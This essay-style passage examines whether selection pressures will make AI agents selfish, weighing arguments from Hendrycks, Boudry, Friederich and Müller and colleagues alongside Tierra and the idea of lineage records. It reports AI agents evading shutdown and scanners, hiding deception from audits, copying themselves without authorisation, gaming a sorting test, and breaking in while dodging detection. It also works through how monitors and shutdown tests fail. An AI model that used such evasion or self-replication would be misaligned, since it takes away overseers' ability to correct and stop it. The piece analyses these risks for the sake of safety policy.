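Hendrycks argues that companies and armed forces will adopt the most effective agents they can get, because those that hold back will lose to rivals. He also expects them to stop checking an agent's work after months without a correction. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it should do better on average.

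How much an agent gains by breaking the law depends on the penalties. Suppose 2 per cent of jobs offer an illegal shortcut that raises the profit on that job by half. An agent that takes every shortcut earns 1 per cent more than a law-abiding one. If agents leave copies in proportion to profit, the ratio of its descendants to the law-abiding agent's rises 2.7-fold over 100 rounds. But if the authorities detect one shortcut in 100, and each detection costs the agent the profit on more than 50 jobs, the law-abiding agent does better.

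Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power as dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

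Boudry and Friederich consider two reasons why AI might differ from nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand deep learning. Boudry and Friederich accept that both differences make AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why either would favour selfishness in particular.

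Competition improves safety where buyers can observe it, which is another reason the aviation comparison is weaker than it looks. Plane crashes are widely reported, and the reports name the airline, but a client may never learn what an invoice agent missed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in their components, learning rules and conditions of use. Their paper is the source of the distinction between breeder settings, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem settings, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that a company's preference for docile agents may no longer apply once the agents are used outside the company. Downstream platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers for offensive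 capability.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Many farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and their varied wishes pulled the breeds in different directions. On this view, having many selectors makes AI agents less likely to all end up alike.

Having many selectors doesn't protect against a trick that works on every measure, because they all reward it. The same is true when a firm averages many tests. A hobbyist, a bank and an army may want different agents, but an agent that is awkward to replace has an advantage with all three. If selection pushes AI towards any one selfish trait, being hard to replace seems more likely than aggression.

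### Why domestication changes the prediction

Hendrycks's argument allows that altruism also evolves. Animals help relatives, return favours, and belong to groups that do better because their members cooperate. But AI agents resemble one another more than they resemble people, so helping relatives would mean helping other agents. Agents far more capable than people would have little to gain from trading favours with them. Competition between groups encourages kindness to members and hostility to outsiders, and people might be the outsiders.

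The point about favours applies to a future when agents no longer need people. For now, people supply the money, electricity and computers, so an agent that serves its owner well has a good chance of staying in use. Selection can therefore favour agents that are helpful, but it can also favour agents that only look helpful.

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the idea that natural selection produces selfishness. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. Dogs are more fully domesticated, and many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Like wolves, dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates. A population that meets these conditions can therefore become either fierce or gentle.

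In their view, Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. It uses the broad sense, which includes breeding, to establish that AI agents evolve. It then predicts selfishness from what happens under the narrow sense, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. This objection seems right. To repair the argument, one would have to show either that people will lose control of copying or that they will unintentionally breed for selfishness.

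Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't make a population safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when growers bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry considers it misleading to call such a plant selfish or manipulative, since the growers' wish for profit explains the result. But a product that satisfies its breeders can still harm their customers.

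Müller and colleagues have a stronger objection to the comparison with animals. Breeders selected livestock for milk, size or coat colour, none of which helps an animal escape its owner's control. People select AI for cognitive ability, and people keep control because they have more of it. Boudry answers that chess programs have been improving for decades and now far surpass every human player, but have not become harder to control.

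Chess programs are a poor test because they can only choose moves. A program that can't send an email or start a process has no means of resisting control, however well it plays. The question is whether more capable agents, with tools and accounts, tend to be less controllable in ways that their copies inherit. The equation for several traits represents this tendency as the covariance between capability and controllability. A firm could estimate it by testing whether the descendants of its most capable agents accept shutdown less readily than those of its least capable ones. Neither side of the debate offers such a measurement.

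### What breeders cannot see

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary in PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such testing can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that making a system more useful tends to make it less controllable, which increases the risk.

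Suppose an invoice agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A firm that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the firm then runs 500 copies that each handle 200 tasks a day, it can expect ten disasters a day. The firm would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one disaster beforehand, and the tests would help only if they included the kind of situation that triggers the failure.

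Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that breeding by outward behaviour is risky, but notes that animal breeders did it for millennia without understanding the underlying genetics. Breeding did sometimes go wrong, and he and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. An AI agent could likewise do great harm through a fault its breeders never saw, without being selfish.

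Deception would make outward behaviour an even less reliable guide. A capable agent might realise that its breeders reject selfish agents and hide its selfishness until it no longer had to. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument nearly circular, because an agent must already be selfish to have any selfishness to hide. They also see no good reason to expect deceptiveness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, which would have to happen for selection to explain such an agent.

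The charge of circularity works against deliberate deception, but not against the simple programs that evolved to stop copying themselves when tested, since they had no aims to conceal. Boudry accepts that selection can produce deception without intention. He thinks that deception currently lowers an AI system's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that show it. But laboratories can retrain a model only for deception they detect, so retraining, like an audit, may favour deception that they miss.

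He also argues that deployed language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because their spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes them. That may be true of a chatbot whose answers don't affect whether it is copied, but it wouldn't be true of bidding agents that a firm copied whenever they won a contract with a false promise.

### Software with no assigned task

*The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray created in 1990. Tierra had no specified goal, and nobody picked which programs survived. It had about thirty kinds of instruction, which Ray chose so that a randomly changed program would usually still run. He put in a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing but copy itself into free memory. The system gave each program short turns on the processor and deleted programs when the memory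 filled up.

Within hours, shorter descendants appeared, some only 45 instructions long. A shorter program takes less time to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a 45-instruction program can make about 1.8 copies in the time the ancestor needs for one. *The Artificial Life Lesson* also describes parasites, programs that had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. They could not reproduce alone, so their success depended on having enough hosts around them. Later, parasites of the parasites appeared, and arms races developed between the exploiters and the exploited.

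Programs in Tierra exploited one another although nobody had rewarded them for it. Copying took time and memory, and one way to save both was to let another program do the work. By contrast, a program designed to repair software once exploited a measure someone had written, passing a sorting test by making the software return an empty list, which counted as sorted. Tierra therefore supports the claim that selection favours selfish traits in ecosystem settings, but it doesn't show how often such settings arise, and its programs exploited one another, not people. Ray also gave his first program the ability to copy itself, which people could withhold from an AI agent.

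Cicala (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied an intermediate case, where programs could replicate spontaneously and the environment also contained problems for them to solve. The problems affected how the programs copied themselves, and the copying changed how their ability to solve problems evolved. Giving software a task therefore does not prevent its replication from influencing how it evolves.

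In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of his argument published in Quillette, Boudry welcomes his opponents' point that AI debates dwell too much on human-level intelligence. Müller and colleagues think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached that level. Biological viruses are a precedent.

Once such software had escaped, attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading across the internet, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from scanners. Each sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. Hidden copies make up 0.9 per cent of the population after one sweep, 45 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The fourth sweep removes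 only about 11 per cent of all copies.

Boudry agrees that such agents would probably be very hard to eradicate, and he expects some to escape eventually. But he predicts a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the escaped ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception, having driven several large animals to extinction, but he thinks this happened because humans were much more intelligent than their prey. So the comparison is reassuring only while defenders have AI systems about as capable as the escaped ones.

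A reader of Boudry's essay also pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves. Even after generations without human control, they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI agents that escaped would likewise start with the habits their makers had given them, and selection would take some time to remove those habits.

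### Selected or already present

Self-preserving behaviour in a simulated world is not by itself evidence of selection, because language models are trained on many stories in which hungry, threatened or hunted creatures try to survive. If a researcher tells a model that its energy is running out and that it will "die" at zero, it may act like one of those creatures in the first round, before any agent has left a descendant. Boudry explains blackmail and other alarming behaviour in laboratory tests in a similar way. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might do, just as a model placed in a romance will declare its love.

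Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, though the ability to copy would let evolution begin.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations with a neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic market. Suppose 30 per cent of agents refuse a dangerous job in the first round and 60 per cent refuse it after ten rounds in which the survivors leave copies. If refusals also reach 55 per cent when copying is random, selection accounts for only about 5 points of the 30-point rise. The experimenter could also repeat the first round under the same rules but without the language of life and death, telling agents that their "session closes" at zero "credits". If refusals then became rare, the original wording would explain most of them.

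Selection can spread a behaviour much sooner if many agents have it from the start. Suppose refusing dangerous jobs gives an agent 10 per cent more copies per round than other agents get. If one agent in 10,000 starts with the trait, it takes about 97 rounds to reach half the population. If 30 per cent start with it, it takes about nine. If training had already supplied a drive for self-preservation, even as imitation of characters in books, selection would only have to make it more common. That would take far less time than the thousands of generations of blind selection that Boudry argues are needed to produce such a drive without a programmer.

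Readers also responded to Boudry by citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents set up a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, which one reader interpreted as self-preservation and replication. Whether or not that interpretation is right, the incident shows what agents could already do. It doesn't establish that selection produced the behaviour. For that, the way OpenAI chose its models would have to have led agents that behaved this way to leave more descendants than others.

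### Who decides when an agent is copied

Both sides treat control over copying as decisive, but they classify the same systems differently. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that produces new versions of itself from an archive of earlier ones, as a step towards an ecosystem setting, because its search is open-ended and improves its own ability to write code. Boudry sees it as selective breeding by people, because people chose the coding tests, the tests largely decide which agents become parents, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right by his own criterion, since the researchers who ran the system could stop it, even though they did not approve each new agent.

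The difficulty is clearest with agents that pay their own costs. An invoice agent with its own account might earn 30 dollars a day and pay 20 for its model and server. If setting up another copy costs 100 dollars, the agent can afford one every ten days. If each copy earns and replicates at the same rate, there will be about 1,000 agents after 100 days. Who controls this growth depends on who starts the copies.

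| Who starts a copy | What a person decides | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, after reviewing the agent's work | Whether to make each copy | Breeder |
| A script that copies any agent with 100 dollars to spare | The rule, once | In between |
| The agent, which rents a server for its copy | Nothing after the first launch | Ecosystem |

In the second case, someone chose profit as the measure, but nobody looks at how the agents earn it. The bidding system in *Economy of Minds* works much like this, although its researchers can switch the whole system off. The third case meets Boudry and Friederich's definition of going feral, even if the agent is still polite and does good work.

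Growth will slow once there are more agents than customers need. Earnings per agent will then fall until the average agent barely covers its costs, and small savings will determine which agents survive. A cheaper way of reading invoices would help an agent survive, but so would leaving bills unpaid or making it hard for customers to cancel. The script would copy agents that did such things, whereas an owner who reviewed every copy could refuse to.

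The power to stop copies matters as much as the power to start them. An owner who holds the password to every account can close them all. But if each agent controls its own money and runs an openly available model on a rented machine, the agents may keep running after the owner decides to end the project.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when some experts consider the collapse of society possible, governments should act on the worst case without waiting for certainty. Boudry objects that this principle does not account for the harm of going without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. Both sides still support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents,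 though they disagree about how near the danger is and how bad it would be.

### Whether a deployment can form a lineage

Regulators would need a way to recognise a system that calls for such controls. Rana and Singh propose assessing five properties of the whole system around a model. The table applies them to the invoice firm and the imaginary agent that rents its own servers.

| Property | Invoice firm | Agent that rents its own servers |
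|---|---|---|
| It can create new instances without a person | No, the firm starts each one | Yes |
| Prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later agents | Yes, prompts | Yes, whatever it copies |
| Something introduces variation | Yes, a model rewrites prompts | Only if it edits its copies |
| Some versions do better than others | Yes, through profit | Yes, through profit |
| It can reach browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions | Only what its work requires | Yes |

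The invoice firm has a complete cycle of variation, inheritance and selection, but the cycle stops whenever the firm stops making copies. The other agent may be less dangerous at first if all its copies are identical, but it could evolve without anyone's help if it gained just one more ability, editing the prompts it passes on. This is a reason to assess the properties together and to reassess them whenever a developer adds a tool.

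Rana and Singh also mention Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If the owner copied the agent along with everything it had learned, the agent's revisions would become inherited variation that selection could act on.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, model merges, reward models and settings. A firm that found one agent leaving its bills unpaid could then look up the agent's ancestors, see when the behavior first appeared, and withdraw every descendant that might have inherited it, instead of examining all its agents separately. As conditions for release, they would also ban agents that obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, give each variant a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and require agents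 to pass shutdown tests specified in advance.

Shutdown tests have to include agents that the firm intends to keep. Suppose the firm retires a random tenth of its agents every round, and some agents evade half of the attempts to shut them down. If the firm notices half of these evasions and removes those agents, 92.5 per cent of the evasive agents survive each round, compared with 90 per cent of the others. Evasion still improves an agent's chance of survival because the firm catches only agents that it was already trying to remove.

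The firm can reverse this by also testing agents that are not due for retirement, restarting those that obey and deleting those it catches evading. At the same detection rate, it must test just over 11 per cent of these agents each round for evasive agents to decline. If it notices only one evasion in ten, even testing every agent every round only stops evasive agents from becoming more common.
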